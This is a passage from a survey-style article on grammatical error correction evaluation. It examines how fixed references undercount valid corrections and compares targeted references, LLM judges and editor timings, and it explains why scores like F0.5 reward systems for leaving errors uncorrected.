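Choshen and Abend also compared the perfect corrector with real systems. With two references, two systems from 2016 scored higher than its 0.42, while changing much less of the text than people do. This comparison was open to challenge at the time, since neither system reached the 56.68 that Bryant and Ng's annotators averaged. Later systems have passed that mark. The best system that Zhan and colleagues retrained, a combination of several models, had an M2 score of 72.68 on CoNLL-2014 before they added any new training data, which is 128% of the human average.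 The human score is low largely because annotators chose different valid corrections, so the ratio could reflect either better correction than a trained native speaker's or a closer match with the habits of two annotators.

### Errors with one answer and errors with many

Bryant and Ng repeated their calculation for separate types of error. With nine references, people score just under 90 on noun number and subject-verb agreement, where corrections usually involve adding or removing a single "s". They score slightly lower on articles, because the choice is between "the", "a" or "an", and no article. Spelling and punctuation, verb tense and word form come next, followed by prepositions.

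Scores are far lower for conjunctions, word order and word choice. Correcting these often means restructuring the sentence or picking one of several synonyms. These corrections are also common. The ten annotators made 4,223 edits to word choice, almost as many as the 4,270 they made to noun number and agreement together.

Recent models show the same pattern when scored against a single reference. Labib and colleagues counted how many of the reference's corrections each model reproduced on the BEA-2019 development set. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had been fine-tuned on learners' essays, while DeepSeek-V3 was only prompted.

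| Type of correction | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 96.0% | 94.7% | 96.2% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 84.5% | 84.5% | 90.8% |
| Noun number | 80.6% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Replacing a verb | 48.2% | 47.9% | 26.9% |
| Replacing a noun | 41.4% | 37.9% | 22.8% |

Labib and colleagues conclude that the models struggle with choices that require an understanding of context. That may partly explain the low scores, but people also score poorly on word choice when other people's corrections serve as the reference. Replacing a wrong noun with a suitable one that differs from the reference would lower a model's score, as would failing to find a suitable noun. DeepSeek-V3 does best of the three on agreement and worst on nouns and verbs. Perhaps the other two learned from the training essays which words the annotators tend to prefer.

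Adding references helps least with errors that can be corrected in the most ways. In the Russian test sets, the second and third references raised scores considerably for punctuation, prepositions and several kinds of grammatical error, but only slightly for vocabulary. Vocabulary changes made up about 29% of the new annotators' edits in the larger set. Palma Gomez and Rozovskaya recommend judging these changes by a method that recognises paraphrases instead.

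### References written by language models

Language models can write references for a fraction of what annotators cost, so researchers have tried using them to supply the missing ones. Zhan and colleagues had four models propose corrections for the BEA-2019 training sentences, each of which had one human reference. The models produced 11.5 corrections per sentence on average, of which an automatic filter kept 3.9. These are a useful addition to training data, but they are few compared with the number of valid corrections a sentence can have. In Choshen and Abend's simulation, a perfect corrector reached an accuracy of only about 0.47 even with ten different human corrections per sentence as references. Zhan and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every valid correction.

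A single reference from a model is no better than a single one from a person, and may be worse. In *LLM-based post-editing as reference-free GEC evaluation*, Östling, Kurfalı and Caines (2025) had eight language models correct the same English sentences without seeing any system's output. The researchers then ranked 12 systems, two human corrections and the uncorrected text by their similarity to each model's version, and compared each ranking with one by human judges. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from −0.28 to 0.56. Outputs that rewrote sentences for fluency generally ranked low, as they would if the reference happened to be worded differently.

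The same models did much better when they saw the source and edited each system's output, which was then scored by how little they had changed it. The correlation was between 0.92 and 0.96 for seven of the eight models. Evidently, the models could recognise good corrections that they had not written.

Rozovskaya and Roth (2026), in *Toward Robust Evaluation for Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction*, also had language models write targeted references. Scores from these references correlated well with scores from targeted references written by people, while scores from the usual fixed references correlated weakly or not at all. A targeted reference can keep any valid wording the system chose, so no one has to predict that wording from among a thousand possibilities.

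## How much credit is lost when outputs are compared with fixed references

Choshen and Abend simulated a perfect corrector. A real system makes mistakes as well as valid edits that are missing from the reference, and scoring against a fixed reference counts both as false positives. Someone therefore has to read a real system's outputs to measure how much credit it loses. Researchers have corrected the outputs by hand, asked judges to compare them with the references, and timed editors as they finished correcting them.

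### Correcting the output instead of the source

The idea of targeted references comes from machine translation. In 2006, Snover and colleagues had people edit a translation until it was fluent and had the right meaning, then counted the edits. Rozovskaya and Roth applied the idea to grammatical error correction in 2021.

Rozovskaya and Roth drew 100 source sentences at random from each of four datasets: CoNLL-2014 and BEA-2019 in English, and RULEC and Lang8, two collections of Russian learners' writing. A correction system can produce a ranked list of candidates for each source, though users normally see only the first. They took the candidates ranked 1, 2, 5 and 10, for a total of 1,600 outputs, and had annotators correct them. One person corrected all the outputs from a given dataset to keep the standard consistent. The annotators consulted the source to preserve its meaning and changed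 only what was needed to make the output grammatical. M2 then scored each output against its corrected version, called the targeted reference, and against one ordinary reference made from the source.

| Rank of output | Edits in the output | Correct by fixed reference | Correct by targeted reference | F0.5, fixed | F0.5, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 84 | 114 | 58.4 | 77.8 |
| 2 | 180 | 87 | 158 | 48.4 | 82.5 |
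| 5 | 200 | 75 | 163 | 40.3 | 76.4 |
| 10 | 220 | 71 | 168 | 34.9 | 71.3 |

When targeted references replace the fixed one, the top outputs gain 19 points and the tenth-ranked ones gain 36. Lower-ranked candidates change more of the text, including its wording, so they lose more credit when the reference is worded differently. Scores against the fixed reference fall steeply from the first candidate to the tenth, but the second candidate scores highest against targeted references. The annotator needed 86 edits to finish the top outputs and 87 to finish the tenth-ranked ones, although their scores against the fixed reference differ by more than 23 points.

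Rozovskaya and Roth conclude that systems perform 20 to 40 points better than standard evaluations show, but that range fits the lower-ranked candidates. The top outputs, which a user would see, gained 17 points on CoNLL-2014, 17 on RULEC and only 5 on Lang8.

### Whether targeted references flatter the system

An annotator who starts from the system's output may leave in wording that they would never have written. The method is meant to give credit for such wording when it is valid, but the score will be too high if the annotator has missed an error or been too lenient.

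The two cases can be hard to tell apart. In the sentence about the actors, the annotator changed the system's "had great performance" to "had great performances" and kept "had", which the ordinary reference replaces with "gave". Against that targeted reference, the output has two true positives (the spelling and the deleted "a") and one false negative (the missing plural). Its F0.5 rises from 0.50 to 0.91, though some readers would still object to "had".

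Rozovskaya and Roth also scored each output against the targeted references for the other three candidates. The top BEA outputs then scored between 60.1 and 63.7, compared with 58.4 against the fixed reference and 77.8 against their own targeted references. The same annotator wrote all the targeted references, so general leniency can explain only a small part of the rise to 77.8. Most of the gain appears only when the annotator corrects the same output that M2 scores. This would happen if each source had many valid corrections, but also if annotators tended to miss errors in the text they were correcting.

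Translators sometimes miss errors of meaning. For *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020), ten people, most of them translation students, corrected machine translations of English talks into German. The system had changed the program name "cadnano" to "Caboano", and the post-edited version kept the mistake. Kreutzer and colleagues call this the "telephone game" effect, in which such an error survives because the sentence reads well and other errors are more obvious.

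The same participants also changed translations that were already adequate and fluent. They left 26% of the sentences unmarked when they only had to mark wrong words, but just 0.3% untouched when they had to correct the translations. Post-editing can therefore reduce the credit a system gets as well as hide its errors, and nobody has measured which effect is larger in grammatical error correction.

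In *Evaluation of really good grammatical error correction*, Östling, Gillholm and colleagues (2023) had an annotator edit systems' corrections of texts by learners of Swedish. The annotator first edited each output without seeing a human correction, then compared the result with one and had to edit again if the meanings differed. The annotator changed about 8% of the characters in GPT-3's outputs, compared with 11% for a neural system trained on artificial errors and 13% for a rule-based one. The annotator also changed about 3% of the characters in corrections by native speakers, so some post-editing is probably a matter of taste.

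The same study shows that comparing outputs with a fixed reference can hide differences between systems. On texts by the most advanced learners, GPT-3 and the other neural system had almost the same GLEU score, 0.65 and 0.63. But in a smaller sample of such texts, GPT-3's outputs needed changes to 5.0% of their characters, compared with 8.7% for the other system. Östling, Gillholm and colleagues suggest that the distance between an output and its post-edited version is perhaps the fairest single measure, for those who have the resources to use it.

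### Why each system needs its own targeted references

In *Potential and Limits of Using Post-edits as Reference Translations for MT Evaluation*, Popović, Arčan and Lommel (2016) tested whether corrections of one system's outputs can be reused to score another system. Professional translators ranked and post-edited the outputs of two statistical and two rule-based translation systems. The table gives each system's BLEU score against each set of post-edits.

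| Post-edits of | Statistical 1 | Statistical 2 | Rule-based 1 | Rule-based 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical 1 | 41.0 | 25.8 | 22.5 | 20.0 |
| Statistical 2 | 27.8 | 35.4 | 21.2 | 19.7 |
| Rule-based 1 | 22.4 | 19.4 | 46.6 | 25.9 |
| Rule-based 2 | 21.7 | 19.4 | 28.8 | 41.3 |
| Translators' ranking (higher is better) | 57.6 | 47.6 | 69.3 | 67.4 |

Every system scores highest against its own post-edits. The translators ranked the second statistical system last, but it comes first when its post-edits serve as the reference for all the systems. When each system is scored only against its own post-edits, the scores are 46.6, 41.3, 41.0 and 35.4, which matches the order of the translators' ranking.

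Post-edits also go out of date. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) examined 24,220 Hindi translations of English texts, produced by an older system at Amazon and then post-edited by people. The post-edited text was closer to the older system's translation in 55% of cases and closer to a newer model's in 24%. Dhaipule and colleagues also retrained the newer model in several ways and scored the results against post-edits. The version that improved most in quality got the lowest BLEU score, lower even than the model's score before retraining. Professional translators confirmed the improvement, finding that the share of its translations that passed all seven quality checks was 13.8 percentage points higher than before retraining.

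Targeted references made for an old system serve only as fixed references when a new system is evaluated. A fair comparison therefore requires new annotation for every system, which is the method's main drawback.

### Judging the disputed corrections

Another approach is to keep the fixed reference and ask someone to rule on each disagreement. The organisers of the CoNLL shared tasks did this in 2013 and 2014 for the alternatives that teams proposed. *The CoNLL-2013 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction* (Ng, Wu and colleagues, 2013) reports that the 2013 rulings raised the winning team's F1 from 31.20 to 42.14. The University of Macau's team, one of five that had proposed answers, moved from fifth place to third, while the Harbin team, which had proposed none, dropped from third to fifth.

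Labib and colleagues avoided this kind of selection by examining all 1,730 of the fine-tuned GPT-4o model's disputed corrections. Two language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, judged whether GPT-4o's correction was better, the reference was better, or the two were equally valid. If the judges agreed, their verdict was final. Otherwise, two people with experience annotating grammatical errors decided, without knowing which system had produced the correction.

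The paper gives the final totals and most of the verdicts on which the language models agreed. The other figures below follow by subtraction.

| Verdict | Language models agreed | People decided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's correction better | 30.87% | 4.74% | 35.61% |
| Equally valid | 13.70% | 24.45% | 38.15% |
| Reference better | 19.77% | 6.47% | 26.24% |
| All disputed corrections | 64.34% | 35.66% | 100% |

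Of the disputed corrections, 73.76% were at least as good as the reference. A third of these were cases that people declared a tie. People declared a tie in more than two thirds of the cases they decided, while the two language models did so in only a fifth of the cases on which they agreed. The models were probably most likely to disagree on close cases.

The procedure cut the human work by 64%, but people did not review the verdicts on which the language models agreed. Labib and colleagues report that the models' judgements matched those of human experts 82% of the time. If the same rate applies to the agreed verdicts, people would have overruled the models on about 12% of the 1,730. Even if the reference was better in all of those cases, 62% of the disputed corrections would still be at least as good as the reference.

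The real error could be larger, because two language models may agree for the same bad reason. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten language-model judges shared so many mistakes that they were only as informative as about 3.5 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accurate models are especially likely to make the same errors. If both judges favor polished prose, they will prefer a needless rewrite to a simple correction, and no person will see the case.

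The figure of 73.76% also leaves out the errors that the model missed, because the judges saw only the corrections it made. A model that made a few safe changes could score very well on this measure while leaving most of a text's errors uncorrected.

The remaining 26.24% aren't all mistakes either, because a correction can be valid and still be worse than the reference. Labib and colleagues did not recompute F0.5 from the verdicts, so we can't tell from their result how many points the model lost.

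The result also comes from a model trained on essays from the same collection as the test essays. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's F0.5 on the BEA-2019 development set from 45.92 to 65.99, probably in part because it taught the model the annotators' habits. Without that training, the model would have made more disputed corrections, and the share of them that were good might have been quite different.

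### Timing the editors

Users of a correction tool may care less about whether its output matches a reference than about how much work is left. In *Time Is Effort*, Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues (2025) measured that remaining work in seconds, with eight professional editors at Scribendi, a text-editing company, and all 5,789 sentences of the CoNLL-2014 and BEA-2019 test sets.

Each sentence came in three versions: the source and the outputs of two neural systems, GECToR and GEC-PD. A different editor corrected each version, so nobody worked faster because they already knew the sentence. Editors working on a tool's output could also see the source. They were told to make minimal corrections and avoid rephrasing. Vadehra and colleagues collected 17,367 timed corrections, then removed those that took more than 250 seconds.

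The editors took an average of 31.16 seconds to correct a source sentence, 26.82 seconds to correct GECToR's output and 27.46 seconds to correct GEC-PD's. GECToR saved about 14% of the time, or 72 minutes per thousand sentences, and GEC-PD saved 12%. The saving is probably modest because an editor has to read the whole sentence even when the output is good. Both tools date from before 2021, and Vadehra and colleagues did not time editors correcting a large language model's output.

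Some edits took much more time than others. Vadehra and colleagues used a linear regression to estimate how much time each type of edit added when the counts of the other types stayed the same. They put the counts on a common scale, so each estimate is the number of seconds added when the count of that type rises by one standard deviation.

| Type of edit | Seconds added |
|---|---|
| Rewriting and paraphrasing | 10.15 |
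| Punctuation | 4.55 |
| Prepositions | 4.03 |
| Verbs (choice of word) | 3.37 |
| Nouns (choice of word) | 3.23 |
| Spelling | 1.87 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 1.16 |

These figures can't be read as seconds per edit, because a type whose count varies widely between sentences will have a larger figure. They still suggest that some errors take an editor much more time than others. F0.5 weights every edit equally, so a system gets as much credit for fixing a spelling as for rewriting a clumsy phrase. A sentence that needed no change took 3.3 seconds less than the regression would otherwise predict. Vadehra and colleagues conclude that deciding whether a sentence is wrong is a considerable part of the work.

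They also used the timings to build a scorer called PEET (Post-Editing Effort in Time). It compares an output with a finished version of the same sentence, extracts the edits with ERRANT, and estimates how many seconds an editor would need to make them. The estimates correlate with the real times at about 0.57 and are off by 16 to 19 seconds on average. A typical sentence takes about half a minute to edit, so PEET is of little use for single sentences, though its errors may partly cancel out over a whole test set.

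Vadehra and colleagues compared PEET's rankings of systems with human judges' rankings from earlier studies. A perfect match would give a correlation of −1, since a better output should take less time to finish. The correlation was −0.96 for systems correcting learners' exam texts and −0.71 for systems correcting Wikipedia texts. On CoNLL-2014 the correlations had the wrong sign, at 0.48 for the systems that entered the original competition and 0.18 for a newer set.

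The likely reason is that PEET needs a finished version of each sentence, and Vadehra and colleagues used fixed references for these rankings. PEET therefore estimated the time needed to turn an output into one particular correction, even if the output was already fine. Among the newer CoNLL-2014 entries, the judges ranked a human rewrite for fluency first and GPT-3.5 second. PEET ranked the human rewrite last of 15, GPT-3.5 fourteenth and the uncorrected source eleventh. Among the entries from the original competition, it ranked the uncorrected source first. Using fixed references can thus distort an estimate of time, just as it lowers F0.5, and the remedy is again to have someone correct the output itself.

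### What each method counts as a loss

The output "the actors performed very well" illustrates the difference. Its M2 score is 0.50 with the fixed reference and 1 with the targeted one, a loss of half the maximum score. A judge who compared it with "gave a great performance" would probably call the two equally valid, so it would count as one good correction denied credit, however many edits a scorer divided it into. A professional editor would change nothing, so a timer would record only the time spent reading the sentence.

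The methods also treat missed errors differently. A targeted reference includes repairs for errors the system missed, whereas missed errors don't affect the result in the comparison by Labib and colleagues. In the BEA sample, the top outputs contained 114 of the 217 edits in the targeted references, so recall was just over half even though the F0.5 was a generous 77.8. An editor has to spend time on each missed error.

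The results from targeted references give a rough equivalent of the 73.76% for GPT-4o. The fixed BEA reference rejected 41 of the 125 edits in the top outputs, and the targeted references accepted 30 more edits than the fixed one did. If the annotator also kept every edit in the fixed reference, then 30 of the 41 rejected edits, or 73%, were acceptable. The close match with GPT-4o's figure is partly luck, because the same calculation gives 62% for RULEC, 59% for CoNLL-2014 and 21% for Lang8. The share of rejected edits that deserve credit depends on the system, the texts and the annotators, so no standard adjustment to a published score can make up for what the references lack.

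## Why the score rewards leaving text alone

Developers usually keep the version of a system that scores highest. When the references lack many valid corrections, the highest-scoring version can be one that leaves errors in the text.

### When it pays not to correct

Choshen and Abend imagine a system that has flagged a phrase as probably wrong. It can make the correction it considers most likely or leave the phrase alone, and it earns a reward if the result matches a reference. Three probabilities decide which choice is better:

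- *p*<sub>detect</sub>, the chance that the phrase really contains an error
- *p*<sub>correct</sub>, the chance that it contains an error and the system's correction is valid
- *p*<sub>coverage</sub>, the chance that a valid correction is among the references

If the system leaves the phrase alone, it earns the reward only if there was no error, which has a probability of 1 − *p*<sub>detect</sub>. (This assumes that annotators leave sound phrases as they are.) If it makes a correction, the correction has to be valid and also be among the references. Leaving the phrase alone therefore pays better when:

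*p*<sub>correct</sub> × *p*<sub>coverage</sub> < 1 − *p*<sub>detect</sub>

Suppose the phrase has an 80% chance of being wrong, the system has a 70% chance of correcting it validly, and the references cover a quarter of the valid corrections. Correcting the phrase earns the reward 0.7 × 0.25 = 17.5% of the time and leaving it alone earns the reward 20% of the time, so the system maximizes its reward by leaving it alone. A reader would prefer the correction, which is valid 70% of the time. If the references covered every valid correction, correcting would also earn the reward 70% of the time. Correcting becomes the better choice for the reward once coverage passes about 29%.

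Some scores also penalise wrong edits. Choshen and Abend write α for the size of this penalty relative to the reward for a valid correction. If *q* stands for *p*<sub>correct</sub> × *p*<sub>coverage</sub>, abstaining pays better when:

*q* − α(1 − *q*) < 1 − *p*<sub>detect</sub>

If the penalty is half the reward, the system in the example should correct only if coverage is above 67%. If penalty and reward are equal, coverage must be above 86%.

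F0.5 favors leaving text alone when an edit is unlikely to match the reference, although it gives no credit for leaving a correct phrase unchanged. The score equals 1.25 times the number of output edits that match the reference, divided by the number of edits in the output plus a quarter of the number in the reference. An extra edit always adds 1 to the denominator but adds to the numerator only if it matches. With a single reference, it therefore raises the expected score only if its chance of matching is more than 0.8 times the current F0.5. That chance must be above 48% for a system that scores 0.60 and above 64% for one that scores 0.80. A valid correction with many possible wordings may not match the reference, and a higher-scoring system loses more when it doesn't.

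### Whether systems behave this way

Choshen and Abend compared the references with the outputs of the 12 CoNLL-2014 entries and three later systems. An official annotator changed six words in 36 sentences, while no system changed six words in more than five sentences. One source sentence was "This is especially to people who are overseas". The annotators wrote "especially true for people" and "especially relevant to people". No system supplied the missing adjective. Three changed "to" to "for", two made other small changes, and ten changed nothing.

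The systems tried to correct the largest share of errors in spelling, plurals, comparatives and articles, which have few valid corrections. They tried to correct the smallest share when the writer had chosen the wrong verb, noun, preposition or pronoun. Punctuation was an exception, since the systems often left errors uncorrected even though there are few ways to fix them.

These systems may have been unable to make the harder corrections. To separate ability from incentive, Choshen and Abend took one system's hundred best candidates for each sentence and selected the one with the highest F-score against different numbers of references. With more references, the selected candidates changed more words. The system's ability can't explain this, because the candidates were the same each time. In a similar test on text simplification, the outputs selected from a neural model left 50 sentences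 unchanged with one reference and 29 with eight. Both tests only selected among finished outputs, because no collection had enough references to retrain a system.

Rozovskaya and Roth found many of the missing corrections further down the systems' ranked lists. The table gives the number of edits in their samples of 100 sentences.

| Sample | Reference | Top output | Tenth output |
|---|---|---|---|
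| CoNLL-2014 | 289 | 156 | 266 |
| BEA-2019 | 202 | 125 | 220 |
| RULEC (Russian) | 202 | 90 | 194 |
| Lang8 (Russian) | 232 | 98 | 225 |

They conclude that the disincentive applies only to a system's top-ranked output. The contrast between top-ranked and lower-ranked outputs is sharpest for vocabulary and miscellaneous changes in Russian. In the two samples, the references contain 50 and 62 such edits, the top-ranked outputs contain none, and the tenth-ranked outputs contain 17 in each sample.

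People correct the same text in different ways, which could produce this ranking. Suppose that 20% of annotators would leave a phrase alone and the other 80% would change it in ten equally popular ways. Each new wording then has a probability of 8%, so the unchanged phrase is the most likely single answer, even though most annotators would change it. A system that has learned these probabilities accurately will rank the unchanged phrase above all the corrections, so users won't see them.

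### Professional editing lowers the score

If the references miss many valid corrections, improving a text can lower its score. Vadehra and colleagues timed professional editors as they corrected the outputs of two tools, and scored the edited texts against the official references. The table shows the results for one of the tools, GECToR, and for GRECO, a later system that combines the outputs of several others.

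| Text | CoNLL-2014 precision | CoNLL-2014 recall | CoNLL-2014 F0.5 | BEA-2019 precision | BEA-2019 recall | BEA-2019 F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECToR's output | 64.0 | 45.9 | 59.3 | 66.8 | 58.4 | 64.9 |
| The same, after editing | 50.5 | 61.1 | 52.3 | 48.2 | 71.4 | 51.6 |
| GRECO's output | 79.4 | 48.7 | 70.5 | 86.5 | 63.1 | 80.5 |

The edited texts contain more of the reference edits than either system's output, yet they have the lowest F0.5. The precision and recall figures imply that editing increased the number of changes to the source by about 70%. Roughly 31% of the additional changes matched a reference on CoNLL-2014, and 21% on BEA-2019. By the rule for F0.5, more than 47% and 52%, respectively, would have had to match to raise the score. These figures are estimates, because the scorer can switch to a different reference when the output changes. GRECO made about half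 as many changes as the edited texts contain.

The editors may have gone beyond the minimal corrections they were asked for. Vadehra and colleagues attribute the lower precision to paraphrases and rewrites that are not in the references. If many of these were needless, the F0.5 penalty was appropriate under the stated goal.

The editors' corrections do not seem unusually free compared with other people's. Their three sets of corrections score between 50.9 and 53.7. Eight of the ten annotators in Bryant and Ng's study had no part in writing the official CoNLL-2014 references, and their corrections score between 46.9 and 56.4.

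Differences in habit between the editors and the official annotators probably explain part of the drop. Vadehra and colleagues also used a correction of the source by one of the editors' colleagues as the reference. Against that reference, GECToR's output scored 45.8 on CoNLL-2014 and 45.0 on BEA-2019, and the edited version scored 44.2 and 45.9. The large drop disappears, but editing still does little or nothing to raise the score, even though the reference comes from the same company and follows the same instructions. Vadehra and colleagues did not have the additional edits judged one by one, so the share that was needless is unknown.

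### Systems that outscore people

In *Grammatical Error Correction: Are We There Yet?*, Qorib and Ng (2022) repeated Bryant and Ng's comparison using newer systems. Against nine references, a T5 model scored 78.63 and a combination of two GECToR models scored 80.91, while people averaged 72.58.

Qorib and Ng then read 100 of the two systems' lowest-scoring outputs on the BEA-2019 development set. GECToR left "The first place was gotting by us" unchanged, and T5 turned it into "The first place was got by us". The reference was "We won first place". Neither system changed "I like personality with childlike", and neither corrected "get alone with" to "get along with" in a sentence about a traveller and a companion.

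Qorib and Ng conclude that the systems have not outperformed people in practice. Because they picked the worst outputs, their sample shows what kinds of error the systems miss but is little guide to how often they miss them. One of the supposed failures is also doubtful. Both systems wrote "There is a little kitchen, a great bedroom", and Qorib and Ng insist on "There are", although many careful writers use the singular when the first item in a list is singular.

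Several of the clear failures are phrases that need rewording. When a phrase can be reworded in many ways, as these can, the inequality predicts that a system will leave it alone. Qorib and Ng suggest a related cause, that systems see few examples of rewording in training because annotators who make minimal edits seldom reword a phrase.

### What fine-tuning teaches

A large language model that has only been prompted, without training on annotated essays, tends to over-correct. Fine-tuning on such essays changes this. It raises GPT-4o's F0.5 on the BEA-2019 development set by 20 points in Labib and colleagues' results table (22 in the paper's text), but part of that gain may come from imitating the annotators' habits.

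Two metrics that use no references, IMPARA and Scribendi, show much less improvement. GPT-4o's IMPARA score rises only from 0.756 to 0.777, and its Scribendi score falls from 0.684 to 0.519. DeepSeek-V3, which Labib and colleagues only prompted, scores 0.775 on IMPARA, almost the same as the fine-tuned GPT-4o, although its F0.5 is 17 points lower. This is weak evidence, because both metrics have biases of their own.

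The fine-tuned models' advantage also shrinks on essays that other people annotated. The fine-tuned GPT-4o leads DeepSeek-V3 by 16.7 points on the BEA-2019 development set, but by only 8.3 on CoNLL-2014. For a fine-tuned Llama 3.3, the lead shrinks from 14.9 points to 3.6. This could be because the models learned their annotators' habits, but it could also be because CoNLL-2014 has a second reference for each sentence. Imitation may well account for a large part of the gain. Labib and colleagues did not test this directly by having people compare GPT-4o's corrections before and after fine-tuning.

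Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz (2025), in *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, show how much a model can gain from learning to leave correct text unchanged. They trained Google's Gemma 2 on three versions of the same data. The first contained only sentences with errors, and the second also included the sentences that annotators had left unchanged. The third added every corrected sentence again, paired with itself, so that the correction for "Alice has a cat" is "Alice has a cat".

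| Training data | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | GLEU on JFLEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only sentences with errors | 60.7 | 58.8 | 60.3 | 58.2 |
| With unchanged sentences | 69.0 | 57.1 | 66.2 | 58.7 |
| With corrected sentences added as well | 71.4 | 53.4 | 66.9 | 58.2 |

The added pairs contain no repairs, yet F0.5 rises by 6.6 points from the first version to the last. Recall falls by 5.4 points, and the score on JFLEG, whose references aim for natural English, stays the same. Some of the gain reflects real skill, since a good corrector has to recognise a sentence that needs no correction. But the last version leaves more of the annotated errors in place than the second version does, and still has a higher F0.5.

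Staruch and colleagues went further and used only correct sentences in the final stage of training their best model. There, they write, the model "only learns to not apply corrections to texts". The resulting system set a new single-model record on the BEA-2019 test set.

A system sometimes scores better by leaving an error in place, because the reference misses it too. Staruch and colleagues estimate that at least 5.2% of the references in the BEA-2019 development set are wrong, mostly because the annotator overlooked something. A system that fixes an overlooked error gets a false positive.

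*Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) has a language model over-correct on purpose to catch as many errors as possible, then removes the surplus edits in a second step. When general-purpose models such as GPT-4-Turbo performed the second step, recall rose but precision fell, and the overall score dropped. The models seem to find errors more easily than they learn which ones the annotators would have left alone.

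### Training on the score itself

Reinforcement learning makes the incentive explicit, because the model produces several outputs and training favours those with the highest reward. In *Harnessing Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Grammatical Error Correction*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2025) took F0.5 into account when designing a reward for Chinese sentences.

| Source sentence | What the model does | Reward |
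|---|---|---|
| Correct | leaves it alone | 4.0 |
| Correct | changes it | −0.1 |
| Faulty | produces an accepted correction | 2.1 |
| Faulty | produces anything else | 0.1 |
| Faulty | leaves it alone | −0.05 |

Leaving a correct sentence alone scores almost twice as many points as correcting a faulty one. The paper's formula gives 4 points for leaving a correct sentence alone, but according to its text, 6 worked better. Suppose again that a sentence has an 80% chance of being faulty. Correcting it then gives a higher expected score than leaving it alone only if the output has more than a 35% chance of matching an accepted answer, compared with 20% under Choshen and Abend's simple rule. With 6 points, the threshold would be 55%.

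Recall rose with such a reward, although one might expect the model to under-correct. On the main test set, recall rose from 46.2 to 47.0 and precision from 58.0 to 60.7. On a second set, which differed from the training data, recall rose from 41.7 to 47.9 and precision from 47.9 to 62.0, although the model made about a tenth fewer edits. This is good evidence that under-correction is not inevitable. The inequality gives the better choice for a system of fixed ability, but training can also improve that ability. A model that gets better at telling faulty sentences from sound ones can earn the large reward while still correcting errors.

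Li and colleagues avoided the usual English test sets because language models' fluent rewrites tend to score badly on them. We therefore can't infer from their result how the same reward would affect a model that corrects English learners' essays, where coverage is known to be low.

Other recent work on Chinese uses different rewards. *CSRP* (2026) favours corrections that improve the text a lot with few edits, to curb over-correction. *VAA-CSEC* (2026) describes a method called CEC-Zero, which uses no human corrections and rewards a model when its own candidate corrections agree. This reward doesn't depend on an annotator's wording, but it could still favour errors with one usual correction, since candidates will agree less when there are many ways to fix a phrase.

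A reward based on human preferences could remove coverage from the inequality, because a valid correction would earn credit whatever its wording. *Beyond Reference-Based Evaluation* (Wu, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to predict which of two corrections people would prefer, and used its predictions to steer a Llama 3 model as it wrote, without retraining it. The best of three steering methods raised the average predicted quality from 3.02 to 3.53, and the other two lowered it slightly. GPT-5 chose the best method's corrections over the unsteered model's 64% of the time.

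The first of these results is partly circular, because the model that steered the corrections also scored them. Wu and colleagues report no human ratings of the steered outputs and warn that the preferences come from a single dataset and may not hold for other writers or styles of correction.

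## Minimal correction and fluent rewriting as two different goals

Some outputs differ from a reference only in wording, while others suit a different goal, such as writing smooth prose when the annotators fixed only the errors.

Adding more reference corrections only partly solves the problem of differences in wording, because so many valid corrections are rare. It helps little when the system and the annotators have different goals. If ten annotators all try to change as little as possible, hardly any of them will restructure a clause that is already grammatical. A system that restructures it will probably match none of their corrections, and adding another annotator with the same instructions won't change that.

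### One sentence corrected both ways

*Reassessing the Goals of Grammatical Error Correction* (Sakaguchi, Napoles and colleagues, 2016) defined the two goals through its instructions to annotators. For *minimal correction*, annotators had to make "the smallest number of changes so that each sentence is grammatical". For *fluent rewriting*, they could change whatever was necessary to make the sentence look as if a native speaker had written it.

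Napoles and colleagues illustrate both goals with one learner's sentence in their paper on JFLEG, the test set with four natural-sounding references per sentence.

| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Source | they just creat impression such well that people are drag to buy it. |
| Minimal correction | They just create an impression so well that people are dragged to buy it. |
| Fluent rewriting | They just create such a good impression that people are compelled to buy it. |

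The minimal correction is grammatical, but few native speakers would say that people are "dragged to buy" something. The fluent version fixes that too, but it moves a phrase and replaces the writer's verb.

The two versions share only two edits, the capital letter and the spelling of "create". If a scorer counts the moved phrase as a deletion and an insertion, each version has three edits that the other lacks. Each therefore gets an F0.5 of 0.40 when the other is the reference, although both follow their instructions exactly. An output such as "They just make such a good impression that people feel forced to buy it" would also lose points against the fluent version, but only for its wording. A second fluent reference might contain that wording, but a second minimal one almost certainly wouldn't.

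Sakaguchi and colleagues collected both minimal and fluent corrections of the CoNLL-2014 sentences from experts and screened crowdworkers. Because both kinds started from the same sentences, most of the difference between them comes from the instructions the correctors were given.

| Annotators | Goal | Changes per sentence | Both annotators wrote the same sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | minimal | about 2 | 38.7% |
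| Experts | fluent | about 4 | 15.3% |
| Crowdworkers | minimal | about 2 | 21.8% |
| Crowdworkers | fluent | about 7 | 5.9% |

There are more ways to rewrite a sentence fluently than to correct it minimally, so a set of fluent references will miss more valid outputs than a minimal set of the same size. An evaluator who switches to fluent references to suit a language model removes the mismatch in goals, but the metric will then penalize more valid outputs for wording that differs from the references.

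### How JFLEG's references differ from those of CoNLL-2014

The official annotators of CoNLL-2014 had to mark the shortest faulty stretch of text and label it with an error type. Sakaguchi and colleagues argue that such labels lead annotators to focus on errors that are easy to name, such as a wrong verb tense, rather than on sentences that merely sound unnatural. Even so, CoNLL-2014 is not a pure test of minimal correction, because its official corrections change more than the experts' minimal ones, though less than the fluent ones.

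JFLEG isn't a pure test of fluent rewriting either. Its crowdworkers used no labels, but they had to keep as much of the original as possible. Napoles and colleagues examined 100 of the corrections and found repairs of one or two words in 69% and more extensive rewriting in only 25%. They also found that 23% of the corrected sentences still sounded awkward.

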